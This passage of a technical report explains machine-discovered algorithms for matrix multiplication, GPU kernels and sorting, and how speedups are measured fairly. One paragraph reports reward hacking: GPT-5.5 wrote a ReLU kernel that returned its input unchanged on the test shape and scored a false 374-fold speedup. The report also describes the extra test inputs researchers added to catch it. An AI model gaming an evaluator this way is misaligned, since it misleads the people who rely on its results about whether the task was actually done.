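# Machine-discovered improvements to matrix multiplication, sorting and GPU kernels

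## Matrix multiplication, sorting and GPU kernels, and how a speedup is measured

Since 2022, automated search programs have found new procedures for multiplying small matrices, shorter routines for sorting short lists, and faster code for the graphics chips (GPUs) used to train AI models. The best known come from Google DeepMind. AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, AlphaDev (2023) searched for shorter sorting routines, and AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model to rewrite programs and an automatic scorer to pick the ones worth keeping. Since early 2025, researchers have also used general-purpose language models to write GPU code directly. Training a large model consists mostly of a few low-level operations repeated many times, so a small saving in one of them could be worth a lot of money, depending on how much of the total time the operation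 takes and how carefully the saving was measured.

### Why training is mostly matrix multiplication

A typical layer of a neural network computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the results. The weights form a table of numbers, called a matrix. Training programs process many examples at once, so the inputs form a second matrix, and the layer computes all its outputs by multiplying the two matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2mkn floating-point operations (FLOPs, meaning additions or multiplications of two decimal numbers) to multiply an m×k matrix by a k×n matrix, because each of the mn entries in the result needs k multiplications and k − 1 additions.

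The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, stacks many layers of the same shape. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), a paper on Nvidia's training software, gives the operation count for one layer as 24Bsh² + 4Bs²h, where B is the number of text sequences in a batch, s is their length in tokens (word pieces), and h is the number of values that represent each token. Every term comes from a matrix product. Attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, contributes 8Bsh² + 4Bs²h, and the two weighted-sum steps after it contribute 16Bsh².

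That count covers only the forward pass, in which the model produces an output. Training also has a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change to reduce the error. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) explains that for each forward product C = AB, the backward pass computes two more products, one for the gradient of A and one for the gradient of B. Training therefore takes about three matrix products for each one needed to run the model.

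A transformer layer also has other steps, such as normalisation (rescaling a set of values) and functions that act on each number separately, but they add almost nothing to the arithmetic. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) profiled one layer of BERT-large, a language model from Google, as PyTorch trained it on an Nvidia V100 GPU. Matrix products made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time, which is why counting operations is a poor guide to speed.

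### Kernels, and what sets their running time

A kernel is a small routine that runs one operation, such as a matrix product or attention, on a GPU or similar chip. CUDA is Nvidia's programming system for writing GPU kernels. Most people who train models never write kernels. They describe the model in PyTorch, a Python library, which calls ready-made kernels, including those in cuBLAS, Nvidia's heavily tuned library for matrix operations. By default, PyTorch runs in "eager" mode, one operation at a time. Its optional compiler, torch.compile, merges and optimises operations before running them, so it is harder to beat than eager mode.

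A kernel has to fetch its numbers from the GPU's main memory, do the arithmetic, and write the results back. Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook on scaling models, put this into two formulas:

$$T_{math} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per second}}, \qquad T_{comms} = \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}$$

A chip can usually compute and move data at the same time, so a kernel's running time is close to the time taken by the slower of the two. A kernel is compute-bound when the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound when the data movement does. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a kernel must do roughly 300 operations for every byte it fetches to keep the arithmetic units busy.

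Suppose an H100 multiplies a batch of 512 tokens by an 8,192×8,192 weight matrix. The arithmetic takes about 69 microseconds at peak speed and the data movement about 45, so the product is compute-bound. With a batch of 64 tokens, the arithmetic takes under 9 microseconds, but the data movement still takes about 41 because the weight matrix is the same size. The arithmetic units are idle almost 80% of the time, and a kernel with half as many multiplications would be no faster.

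Large matrices also don't fit into the small, fast memory on the chip, so a kernel has to cut the product into blocks and fetch them in turn, which is called tiling. Austin and colleagues' formula gives about b/2 operations per byte fetched for a square block of side b. On an H100, computing a block takes as long as fetching it when b is about 600. Smaller blocks leave the chip waiting for data, and blocks that are too big overflow the fast memory.

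Steps other than matrix products use the GPU less efficiently because they do very little arithmetic on each number they fetch. In the BERT layer that Ivanov and colleagues profiled, normalisation steps did 0.17% of the arithmetic and took 25.5% of the time, while element-wise steps did 0.03% and took 13.5%. GPUs also have special units for matrix products. According to Horace He's *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (2022), these units, called Tensor Cores, account for the 312 trillion operations a second advertised for Nvidia's A100, and anything else gets at most 19.5 trillion. But He attributes most of the slowdown to memory. Taking the cosine of a large array twice in a row with two separate kernels requires four trips to main memory, a read and a write for each kernel. One merged kernel makes two trips and takes half the time. This merging is known as operator fusion,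 and He calls it the most important optimisation in deep-learning compilers. PyTorch's eager mode can't do it because it starts each operation without knowing the next.

A faster kernel does not reduce two other delays. One is the time software takes to launch kernels. Horace He measured about 280,000 operations a second for PyTorch on tiny inputs. This overhead takes up much of the running time for small tasks but very little for large ones. The other delay is the time that the many chips in a big training run spend exchanging data over a network.

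### Where sorting fits

Sorting, or putting a list of items in order, matters mainly outside AI. Databases, search engines and many other programs do it constantly. Standard libraries typically split a long list into pieces of a few items and sort each piece with a short fixed routine. Programs run these routines so often that the savings from removing even one processor instruction can add up across all the computers that use the library.

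Training a neural network hardly uses sorting routines. Ivanov and colleagues divided a transformer layer's operators into matrix products, normalisations and element-wise steps, which together account for all of its running time. None of these involves sorting. Training programs do sort in places, for instance to group texts of similar length while preparing the data, but usually on CPUs rather than GPUs. A shorter sorting routine may benefit computing in general and still have almost no effect on the cost of training a model.

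### Speedup, and the trouble with percentages

Speedup is the old running time divided by the new running time. A speedup of 1.25 cuts a 100-second job to 80 seconds, saving 20% of the time. In general, a speedup of S saves a fraction 1 − 1/S of the time. A speedup below 1 means the new code is slower.

Percentages are less clear because a "23% speedup" normally refers to either speed or running time. The paper on *AlphaEvolve* reports an average "23% kernel speedup" for a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models, and Google DeepMind (2025) also announced a 23% speedup. If this means 23% more work per second, the speedup is 1.23 and the kernel takes 18.7% less time. If it means 23% less time, the speedup is 1.30.

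Careful people slip here. Ivanov and colleagues reported a speedup of 1.30 over general-purpose frameworks and wrote that their optimisations could save $3.6 million on GPT-3, a model whose training they priced at $12 million. That is exactly 30% of the cost. A speedup of 1.30 saves 23%, or about $2.8 million, so it looks as though they read the one number as the other. (The rest of the estimate is shaky for another reason: it assumes that a gain measured on a BERT layer carries over to a far larger model.)

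### Amdahl's law

A fast kernel speeds up a whole program only as far as the program depended on it. If a part takes a share p of the total time, and its speedup is s, then the speedup of the whole is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, relates a program's overall speedup to the share of its time spent in the part that was made faster. If one kernel takes 20% of a training run's time, making it 1.25 times as fast cuts the run to 80% + 16% = 96% of its original time, a speedup of 1.04. Even if the kernel took no time, the run would still need 80% of its original time, so its speedup could never exceed 1.25.

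The share p must be a share of running time, not of operations. On the BERT figures, if matrix multiplication took no time, the speedup would be about 2.6-fold, but using its share of operations for p would give 500-fold. The law also holds only when the parts run one after another. If a chip computes and fetches data at the same time, shortening whichever already finishes first saves no time.

In 1991 David H. Bailey published a humorous list of twelve ways to mislead people about parallel computers. The second was to quote a kernel's performance figure as though it applied to the whole program. Hager's *Fooling the masses with performance results on parallel computers* reproduces the list.

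### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a program actually reaches. For training runs the usual version is model FLOPs utilisation, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) defines as the number of tokens processed per second over the number that the hardware could process at its peak. That peak is

$$R = \frac{P}{6N + 12LHQT}$$

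where P is the hardware's peak rate for matrix multiplication and the denominator counts the operations that one token needs. N is the number of weights in the model. Each weight costs a multiplication and an addition, three times over, for the forward product and the two backward ones, hence 6N. The other term covers attention, with L layers, H attention heads of size Q, and sequences of T tokens.

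Utilisation limits how much better code can speed up a run. A run at 50% of peak could at best go twice as fast on the same chips with the same arithmetic. The practical limit is lower, because Austin and colleagues estimate that H100s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their advertised peak, and Google's TPUs (its own AI chips) about 95%. On H100s, the run at 50% could therefore go perhaps 1.7 times as fast. Better kernels alone can't achieve all of that speedup, since part of the lost time goes to the network and to other waiting. There was room for improvement in 2020, when Ivanov and colleagues cited 30% of peak for Megatron, one of the better-optimised training programs of the day.

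The ceiling applies only if the amount of arithmetic stays the same. An algorithm that needs fewer operations reduces the work required, and so does using less precise numbers, which chips process faster.

### What a fair comparison needs

A speedup is measured against a baseline, the existing code that the new code has to beat, so a weak baseline inflates the speedup. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 250 PyTorch tasks for which a language model must write kernels that run faster than PyTorch's. It scores models by the percentage of kernels that pass a correctness test and exceed a chosen speedup, so an incorrect kernel earns nothing however fast it runs.

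Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that the benchmark's PyTorch baseline had left off TF32, a one-line setting that sends ordinary 32-bit matrix products through the Tensor Cores at slightly reduced precision. Turning it on made the baseline more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks. On the 97 usable tasks that chain several operations together, it cut the average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models tested, from 1.67 to 0.88. Many of the kernels that had seemed faster were using hardware that PyTorch would also have used with TF32 on. A strict 32-bit comparison could leave TF32 off because it rounds the numbers, but the generated kernels would then have to leave it off too.

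The output also has to be right, and a benchmark catches only the errors that its evaluator (the program that checks and scores each candidate) tests for. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The kernel returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test. All the test numbers lay between 0 and 1, so the answer was correct, and the kernel scored a speedup of 374. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a fault in the evaluator without doing the task. To catch it, Zhang and colleagues ran each kernel on three more versions of the inputs, multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. With both this test and the stronger baseline, GPT-5.5's average over all tasks fell from 1.43 to 0.88.

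Evaluators also choose how close an answer must be to count as correct. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes another kernel-writing system, used a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ instead of the 10⁻² it reports for KernelBench. A looser tolerance lets a kernel gain speed by being less accurate.

Test inputs should resemble those the code will handle in use. For AlphaEvolve's matrix kernel, the engineers collected users' actual matrix shapes, let the search optimise the kernel on half of them, and tested the result on the other half. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the shapes fixed, arguing that writing a kernel for one known shape is a legitimate technique. It is, but such a kernel's speedup holds for that shape and is little evidence of a speedup on others.

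Timing is noisy. The first runs of a kernel are often slow because the system is still loading code and allocating memory, and later runs vary with whatever else the machine is doing. *The FM Agent* raised the warm-up from 1 run to 32 and the number of timed runs from 10 to 128. Noise causes the most error when a search tries many candidates and keeps the fastest, because the winner may only have been lucky. Timing the winner again removes most of that error.

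Benchmarks commonly report the average speedup as a geometric mean, which multiplies n speedups together and takes the nth root. A single huge value distorts it much less than it does the ordinary mean, but still raises it. If one kernel has a false speedup of 374 and the other 99 don't change, the ordinary mean is 4.73 and the geometric mean is 1.06. The median, or middle value, stays at 1.00. A reader who sees the median beside the mean can tell whether a gain is widespread or comes from a few tasks.

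A faster kernel may also use more memory, which timing doesn't measure, and a fast kernel is no use if it doesn't fit on the chip alongside everything else. Of the correct kernels GPT-5.5 wrote, 28% had higher peak memory use than PyTorch.

### Three kinds of discovery

A search can find a new algorithm with fewer operations. The standard example of such an algorithm is Strassen's from 1969, which multiplies two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications of numbers instead of the schoolbook method's eight. Anyone can check such a result by algebra, and it holds on every machine. But the new algorithm may not run faster, because saving multiplications usually requires extra additions and data movement, and the chip's matrix units have the schoolbook method built into them.

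A search can also find a shorter instruction sequence for a task programmers already knew how to do, such as sorting three numbers. The measure is then the number of instructions the processor executes, or the time they take. A checker can test a very short routine on every possible ordering of the input, so there is little doubt about its correctness. The value of the result depends on how often programs call the routine.

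The remaining way to get a speedup is to arrange the same arithmetic better on a particular chip, by changing tile sizes, merging operations or reordering the data in memory. Ivanov and colleagues note that most performance work is of this kind and that only some of it changes the algorithm. In their tests, a better data layout sped up matrix products by up to 52%. If a search changes only the tile sizes, the answer stays correct by construction, so AlphaEvolve could work on the Gemini kernel without a separate proof. Merging or rewriting operations can introduce errors, and the GPU kernels that language models write usually involve both. The only measure of success is running time on one type of chip, compared with one baseline, and the gain may disappear on the next generation of hardware.

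## AlphaTensor and the search for algorithms with fewer multiplications, 2022

### Strassen's seven products

Volker Strassen, a German mathematician, saved one of the eight multiplications in a 2×2 product by adding and subtracting entries before multiplying them. With a for the entries of the first matrix, b for the second and c for the result, his method first computes seven products:

$$\begin{aligned}
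m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})
\end{aligned}$$

It then adds and subtracts them to get the result:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12} &= m_3+m_5\\
c_{21} &= m_2+m_4 & c_{22} &= m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6
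\end{aligned}$$

Multiplying out confirms it. For c₁₂, m₃ + m₅ is a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, and the two middle terms cancel.

The method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook method needs four, so it is inefficient when the entries are single numbers. It is useful because the entries can themselves be matrices. The formulas still work in that case because they never assume that ab equals ba, which is generally false for matrices. A program can cut two large N×N matrices into four blocks each and compute the blocks of the result from seven block products instead of eight. The number of operations grows with the cube of the block size for multiplication but only with the square for addition, so for large blocks, saving one product outweighs 14 more additions.

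The program can then compute each of the seven block products the same way. Two steps multiply 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, against 64 for the schoolbook method. Recursing down to single entries takes N^(log₂ 7) multiplications, or about N^2.807, instead of N³. Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood (2026), in *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication*, give the leading constant of Strassen's method, the factor in front of the largest term of its operation count, as 7. The schoolbook method has a leading constant of 2. Full recursion therefore does more arithmetic than the schoolbook method at N = 512 and less at N = 1,024. Practical programs stop after a step or two and use the schoolbook method on the remaining blocks.

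Theorists have since lowered the exponent to about 2.371, but the leading constants are so large that the algorithms are useless on real computers. AlphaTensor belongs to a different line of work, which looks for exact algorithms for small matrices.

### An algorithm as a sum of simple terms

A computer can search for such algorithms once they have a uniform description. A 4×4×4 table can represent the multiplication of two 2×2 matrices, AB = C. If the entries of each matrix are numbered from 1 to 4, row by row, the table has a 1 at position (i, j, k) when the product aᵢbⱼ is part of cₖ, and a 0 elsewhere. Since c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, there are 1s at (1, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1). The whole table has eight 1s and is called the matrix multiplication tensor, T.

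Each multiplication in an algorithm also has a table. Strassen's m₁ multiplies a₁ + a₄ by b₁ + b₄ and adds the result to c₁ and c₄. Three vectors record this: u = (1, 0, 0, 1) for the a's, v = (1, 0, 0, 1) for the b's, and w = (1, 0, 0, 1) for the c's. The table's entry at (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ, which puts a 1 in eight cells. Two of these are correct, a₁b₁ in c₁ and a₄b₄ in c₄, and Strassen's other products cancel the remaining six. For example, subtracting m₅ from c₁ removes a₁b₄.

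An algorithm with R multiplications is therefore a list of R such triples whose tables add up to T:

$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)} \otimes v^{(r)} \otimes w^{(r)}$$

This is a tensor decomposition, and R is its rank. The schoolbook method is the rank-8 decomposition with one term for each 1 in the table. Any list of triples that sums exactly to T gives a correct algorithm, and a computer can check the sum quickly.

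The general problem of finding a short list is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method for it is known, and nobody knows the lowest possible rank even for 3×3 matrices. In 1976 Julian Laderman found a way to multiply 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications instead of 27. Used recursively, his algorithm has an exponent of 2.854, worse than Strassen's. A 3×3 algorithm would need at most 21 multiplications to beat Strassen's.

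Later researchers searched by computer. Numerical optimisation treats the entries of u, v and w as adjustable decimals and shrinks the difference between the sum of their products and T. It tends to produce algorithms whose answers are slightly wrong. Alexey Smirnov added constraints to get exact algorithms, including one in 2013 that multiplies a 3×3 matrix by a 3×4 matrix with 29 multiplications. But according to Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* introduced AlphaTensor, such methods often need substantial human expertise on large cases. Another group encoded the 3×3 problem as a formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, and found thousands of new 3×3 algorithms, all with 23 multiplications.

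### The search as a game

Fawzi and colleagues built AlphaTensor on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that had taught itself Go, chess and shogi. They turned tensor decomposition into a game for one player:

- The state of the game is a table of numbers, which starts as T.
- A move is a choice of u, v and w, with entries from −2 to 2. The program subtracts that term from the table.
- The game ends when the table is all zeros. The moves then form a correct algorithm, with one multiplication per move.
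- Each move costs one point. If the program runs out of moves (the limit was 125), it also pays a penalty based on an estimate of how many more terms the leftover table would need.

Strassen's algorithm corresponds to a game of seven moves. In most of the interesting cases a player has more than 10¹² possible moves at each turn, compared with hundreds in chess or Go, so AlphaTensor can't consider them all. Its neural network, a modified transformer, takes the current table and the last few moves as input and produces a sample of promising moves and a prediction of the final score. Before each move, a tree search plays out several hundred continuations, favouring moves that the network rates likely, that have scored well, and that it has not yet tried often. The program then moves according to how often the search chose each option, and the finished games are used to train the network. Because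 one excellent game is enough, the search scores positions by the average of the top quarter of predicted outcomes, not by the overall average.

Much of AlphaTensor's success came from two additions. The first is extra training data. Decomposing a table is hard but building one from known triples is easy, so the team drew 5 million random sets of triples, added each set up into a table, and trained the network to recover the triples. The second is a change of basis. Rewriting the matrices in other coordinates turns T into a different table of the same rank, and an algorithm found for that table converts back to one for T. AlphaTensor played in about 100,000 such versions and needed to succeed in only one.

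The researchers tested these parts by switching them off one at a time and rerunning the search on 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic. The full system found an algorithm with 49 multiplications. Without the random examples it reached 64, the same as the schoolbook method, and without the changes of basis it reached 58. A version trained only on random examples, and not on its own games, reached 60.

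A single network learned to find algorithms for all matrix sizes up to 5×5 together. Training took about a week on 64 cores of Google's TPU v3, while another 1,600 processes played games on TPU v4 chips.

### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor matched the best known rank for 15 of 20 combinations of matrix sizes and beat it for the five below, though two of those improvements hold only in arithmetic modulo 2.

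| Product | Schoolbook | Best before 2022 | AlphaTensor, ordinary arithmetic | AlphaTensor, modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×4 by 4×5 | 60 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 64 | 49 | 49 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 80 | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | 100 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 125 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

The 4×4 result drew the most attention because nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 in half a century. But the 47-multiplication algorithm works only modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. An identity can hold there and fail for ordinary numbers, because modulo 2 any unwanted term that appears twice vanishes. Neural networks use decimals, so the algorithm can't multiply their matrices. In ordinary arithmetic AlphaTensor only tied with Strassen at 49. (AlphaEvolve's later algorithm for 4×4 matrices needs 48.)

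The 76-multiplication algorithm works on ordinary numbers. Applying it once saves 24% of the block multiplications, compared with 23.4% for two steps of Strassen's method. Used recursively, it has an exponent of 2.821, slightly worse than Strassen's, and the exponents of the other two new algorithms for ordinary numbers are no better. These algorithms are useful mostly for shapes that don't divide evenly by two or four. By combining its small algorithms, the team also set records for more than 70 larger sizes, up to 12×12.

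AlphaTensor also found more than 14,000 essentially different algorithms of rank 49 for 4×4 matrices. Previously, the only known one was Strassen's method applied twice. This variety let the team look for faster algorithms of the same rank.

### The speedups on a V100 and a TPU

Fawzi and colleagues trained a version of AlphaTensor with an extra reward for speed. When a game ended in a correct algorithm, a server compiled it, timed it on a real chip and included the result in the score. The algorithms split 8,192×8,192 matrices into 16 blocks each and used the standard library routine for the block products. The team ran the search separately for an Nvidia V100 GPU and Google's TPU v2.

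Accounts of the speedup disagree. Google DeepMind (2022) announced a gain of 10–20% over commonly used algorithms, and Communications of the ACM wrote "up to 20% faster". *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, gives medians of 8.5% on the GPU and 10.3% on the TPU. Some accounts present the 10–20% as a gain over Strassen's method, but the baseline in the *Nature* paper's figure is the standard method, which on the GPU means cuBLAS. The percentages come from dividing the old time by the new, so 8.5% is a speedup of 1.085 and saves 7.8% of the time.

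| Matrix size | V100, Strassen twice | V100, AlphaTensor | TPU v2, Strassen twice | TPU v2, AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.043 | 1.085 | 1.066 | 1.103 |
| 16,384 | 1.138 | 1.166 | 1.072 | 1.112 |
| 20,480 | 1.213 | 1.239 | 1.084 | 1.139 |

The 8.5% and 10.3% figures are medians of repeated timings at a single size, the one the search had optimised. The 10–20% figure describes the larger sizes reasonably well. At 8,192, the speedup over Strassen's method is much smaller, about 1.04 on the V100 and 1.03 on the TPU. Brown (2022) made the same point on the developers' list of BLIS, an open-source matrix library, the day after the announcement. He recalled earlier work on CPUs in which Strassen's method alone gave a gain of more than 10%.

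The algorithms behind these timings have rank 49, the same as Strassen's method applied twice, so the speed gains don't come from the record ranks. They use more additions than Strassen's, but in a pattern that Google's XLA compiler can merge with other operations more easily. The algorithms are therefore specific to a chip and a compiler. When the team swapped the two algorithms between the chips, the gains fell to 2.8% and 4.4%.

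In simple repeated measurements, one algorithm's speed advantage over Strassen's ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the GPU changes its clock speed as it runs. To correct for this, the AlphaTensor researchers timed the baseline alongside every candidate and locked the clock for the final figures. But they left out the time spent cutting the inputs into blocks and assembling the result, arguing that hand-written CUDA code could do both in almost no time.

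The GPU tests also used 32-bit numbers, which the V100's Tensor Cores don't accept, so both the baseline and the new algorithm ran on the slower general-purpose units. Large models train mostly on 16-bit numbers, which the Tensor Cores do accept. Even if every matrix product in the BERT layer that Ivanov and colleagues profiled ran 1.085 times as fast, the whole layer would run 1.05 times as fast, because those products took 61% of its time.

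### Why fewer multiplications seldom make a faster kernel

Memory traffic is the main obstacle. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FalconGEMM*, a system from Tencent and Nvidia researchers that writes fast-multiplication kernels automatically, split any such algorithm into four stages. It forms sums of A's blocks, forms sums of B's blocks, multiplies the pairs, and combines the products into the result. The sums are memory-bound. With Strassen's method, a kernel reads N² numbers of A and writes 7N²/4 numbers of block sums, then does the same for B. Zhu and colleagues derive a condition for when this pays off. For one step of Strassen's method on square matrices, it reduces to

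$$\frac{N}{26} > \frac{\text{operations per second in matrix products}}{\text{numbers per second from main memory}}$$

This already assumes a kernel that combines the products on the chip without first writing them to main memory. An A100 with a bandwidth of 1.6 trillion bytes a second fetches 0.8 trillion 16-bit numbers a second, and its Tensor Cores do 312 trillion operations a second, so the right-hand side is 390 and N has to exceed about 10,000. For 32-bit numbers, the general-purpose units do 19.5 trillion operations a second and the chip fetches 0.4 trillion numbers a second. The threshold is only about 1,300 because the arithmetic is much slower relative to the memory bandwidth.

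Huang, Rice and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Families of Practical Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, attributed the poor performance of Strassen-like methods on all but very large matrices to memory movement. *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs* (2018) describes a version that beats cuBLAS in 32-bit arithmetic at matrix sizes as small as 1,536. Earlier GPU versions needed sizes of at least 7,168 to break even.

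Splitting the work also disrupts how a GPU schedules it. Zhu and colleagues describe a 4,096×4,096 product on an H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market with far less arithmetic capacity than an H100 but slightly more memory bandwidth. If each processor on the chip has to finish a whole group of seven related tiles, the job takes 28 rounds, compared with 23 if the tiles are spread evenly. That is 21.7% more rounds, while Strassen's method saves only 12.5% of the multiplications. Splitting the groups fixed this but scattered the memory accesses, and the extra traffic pushed the chip to its power limit and slowed its clock from 1.80 to 1.61 GHz. Reordering the work again removed most of the slowdown.

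Rounding is another drawback. Strassen's formulas add large quantities and subtract them again later. If a₂₂ = b₂₂ = 1,000 and all other entries are 1, c₁₁ should be 2, and the method computes it as 1,002,001 + 0 − 2,000 − 999,999. With only three significant digits at each step, the result is −1,000. Real matrices are rarely so lopsided, but the effect accumulates with every level of recursion and matters more with the short number formats used in training. One standard measure of how fast errors can grow is 144 for Strassen's method applied twice and ranges from 136 to 1,046 for AlphaTensor's rank-49 algorithms. Searches modulo 2 avoid the problem because arithmetic in that field involves no rounding.

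The chip's matrix units have the schoolbook method built in, so a program can apply Strassen's formulas only to whole blocks and has to do the extra additions on the slower units.

Careful engineering can overcome some of this. FalconGEMM uses AlphaTensor's published algorithms among others, and falls back on the schoolbook method when its formula predicts no gain. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 960 products with the shapes of layers in three open models. Against the best standard library, the average speedup was about 1.075 on the H20 with 16-bit numbers, 1.076 with 8-bit numbers, and 1.118 on the A100 with 32-bit numbers. On ordinary processors it was 1.12 to 1.18. FalconGEMM beat AlphaTensor's own code by more, 12% to 56%, which suggests that AlphaTensor's code was usually slower than the standard libraries on these shapes.

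With FalconGEMM inside PyTorch, three models processed their inputs 11% to 18% faster on average, a larger gain than the GPU kernels showed in the separate tests. Under Amdahl's law, this is possible only if the models' matrices suited the method better than the test shapes did, or if PyTorch's usual kernels were a weaker baseline than the libraries.

Those tests covered running models, not training them. Fawzi told Communications of the ACM that the AlphaTensor speedups weren't "the same as embedding these algorithms on real world systems". In May 2026 Zhu and colleagues still wrote that few implementations are efficient enough to improve deep learning. There is no published example of such an algorithm in a training run, though a company could use one without disclosing it.

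### Flip graphs, and whether the search needs deep learning

AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 did not last long. The Decoder's *Deepmind AlphaTensor record for matrix multiplication held for a good week* (2022) reported that researchers in Austria had already improved on it, starting from DeepMind's result. Two mathematicians in Linz, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, then introduced a search method with no neural network in it. It starts from any correct algorithm, such as the schoolbook one, and keeps rewriting it. If two terms share a factor, the program can replace them with two others that have the same sum:

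$$A\otimes B\otimes C + A\otimes B'\otimes C' = A\otimes B\otimes (C+C') + A\otimes (B'-B)\otimes C'$$

This rewriting is called a flip. If B and B′ are equal, the last term is zero and the algorithm needs one fewer multiplication. In the "flip graph", each point is a correct algorithm and each link is a flip, and the search is a random walk along the links. Later versions can also split one term into two, which temporarily raises the rank but lets the walk leave dead ends. The walk has a correct algorithm at every step, whereas an AlphaTensor game produces a usable one only if it reaches zero.

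Successive versions of this method have lowered the modulo-2 record for 5×5 matrices from AlphaTensor's 96 multiplications to 93. The record for 6×6 is now 153. Kauers and colleagues search modulo 2 first and then convert the algorithms they find to work on integers, though some can't be converted. In 2026 they reduced the exponent of the 6×6 algorithm from 2.8075 to 2.8019, just below Strassen's 2.8073, by combining some of its recursive products into larger ones. The resulting algorithm uses fewer operations than the schoolbook method from about N = 1,000, but they caution that code might not be faster at that size.

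The method originally ran on ordinary processors. In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2* (September 2026), Medley, Gokul and colleagues moved it to a single Nvidia H200 GPU, where it takes over a billion steps a second. They found a way to multiply 7×7 matrices modulo 2 with 245 multiplications, three fewer than the previous record. They did not record the settings or running time of that search, but they published the algorithm, so anyone can check it.

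They also timed how long the search for 4×4 matrices takes to get from the schoolbook method's 64 multiplications to AlphaTensor's 47. All ten runs succeeded, taking 40 seconds on average. They estimate that Kauers and Moosbauer's code, running the same walk on CPUs that rent for about as much as one H200, would reach only about 52 in five minutes. On 5×5 matrices, they estimate it would do slightly better than the GPU version.

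Comparing forty seconds on one H200 GPU with a week on many TPUs is slightly unfair to AlphaTensor. The H200 is a newer chip, AlphaTensor was learning 20 sizes at once, and Medley and colleagues knew that 47 multiplications were possible and tuned their settings to reach that number quickly. Nobody has yet gone below 47, but for small matrices modulo 2, a random walk with well-chosen moves now matches or beats everything AlphaTensor found, so the search doesn't need deep learning.

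AlphaTensor's remaining advantage is that its reward can be anything a computer can measure, including running time on a particular chip. Optimizing for running time may not require a neural network either. Medley and colleagues propose combining their walk with FalconGEMM to search for algorithms that run fast on given hardware, not just ones with few multiplications.

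## AlphaDev and shorter sorting routines, 2023

DeepMind's next system, AlphaDev, also used measured running time as a reward, this time on ordinary processors. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the program, which searches for short sequences of processor instructions. AlphaDev found new routines for sorting three to eight numbers. These routines are small enough for outsiders to time and try to beat, and two groups soon did.

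### Short routines inside long sorts

Quicksort, the usual method for long lists, picks one item, moves everything smaller to one side of it and everything larger to the other, then repeats this on each side. Once the pieces shrink to a few items, further splitting takes more time than it saves, so libraries switch to fixed routines for exactly three, four or five items. A list of 250,000 numbers can break into 50,000 such pieces, so removing one instruction from the routine can save 50,000 instructions in one sort.

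A common design for these routines is a sorting network, a fixed series of compare-and-swap steps. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. One network for three numbers compares positions 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2. The processor can run these steps without branches because they are the same for any data.

A branch is a point where the next instruction depends on the result of a comparison. Processors predict the result and keep working before the comparison finishes, then discard that work if the prediction was wrong. When a program sorts numbers in random order, the predictions are often wrong. Processors with the x86 instruction set, which Intel and AMD make, also have a conditional move instruction, which copies a number only if the last comparison had a certain result and doesn't require a prediction.

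In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015), Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already tried branch-free sorting networks as the last stage of quicksort. They expected no real advantage based on the number of comparisons and swaps, but measured significant speedups. The networks ran faster because modern processors execute several independent instructions at once and conditional moves avoid branches.

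### Superoptimisation

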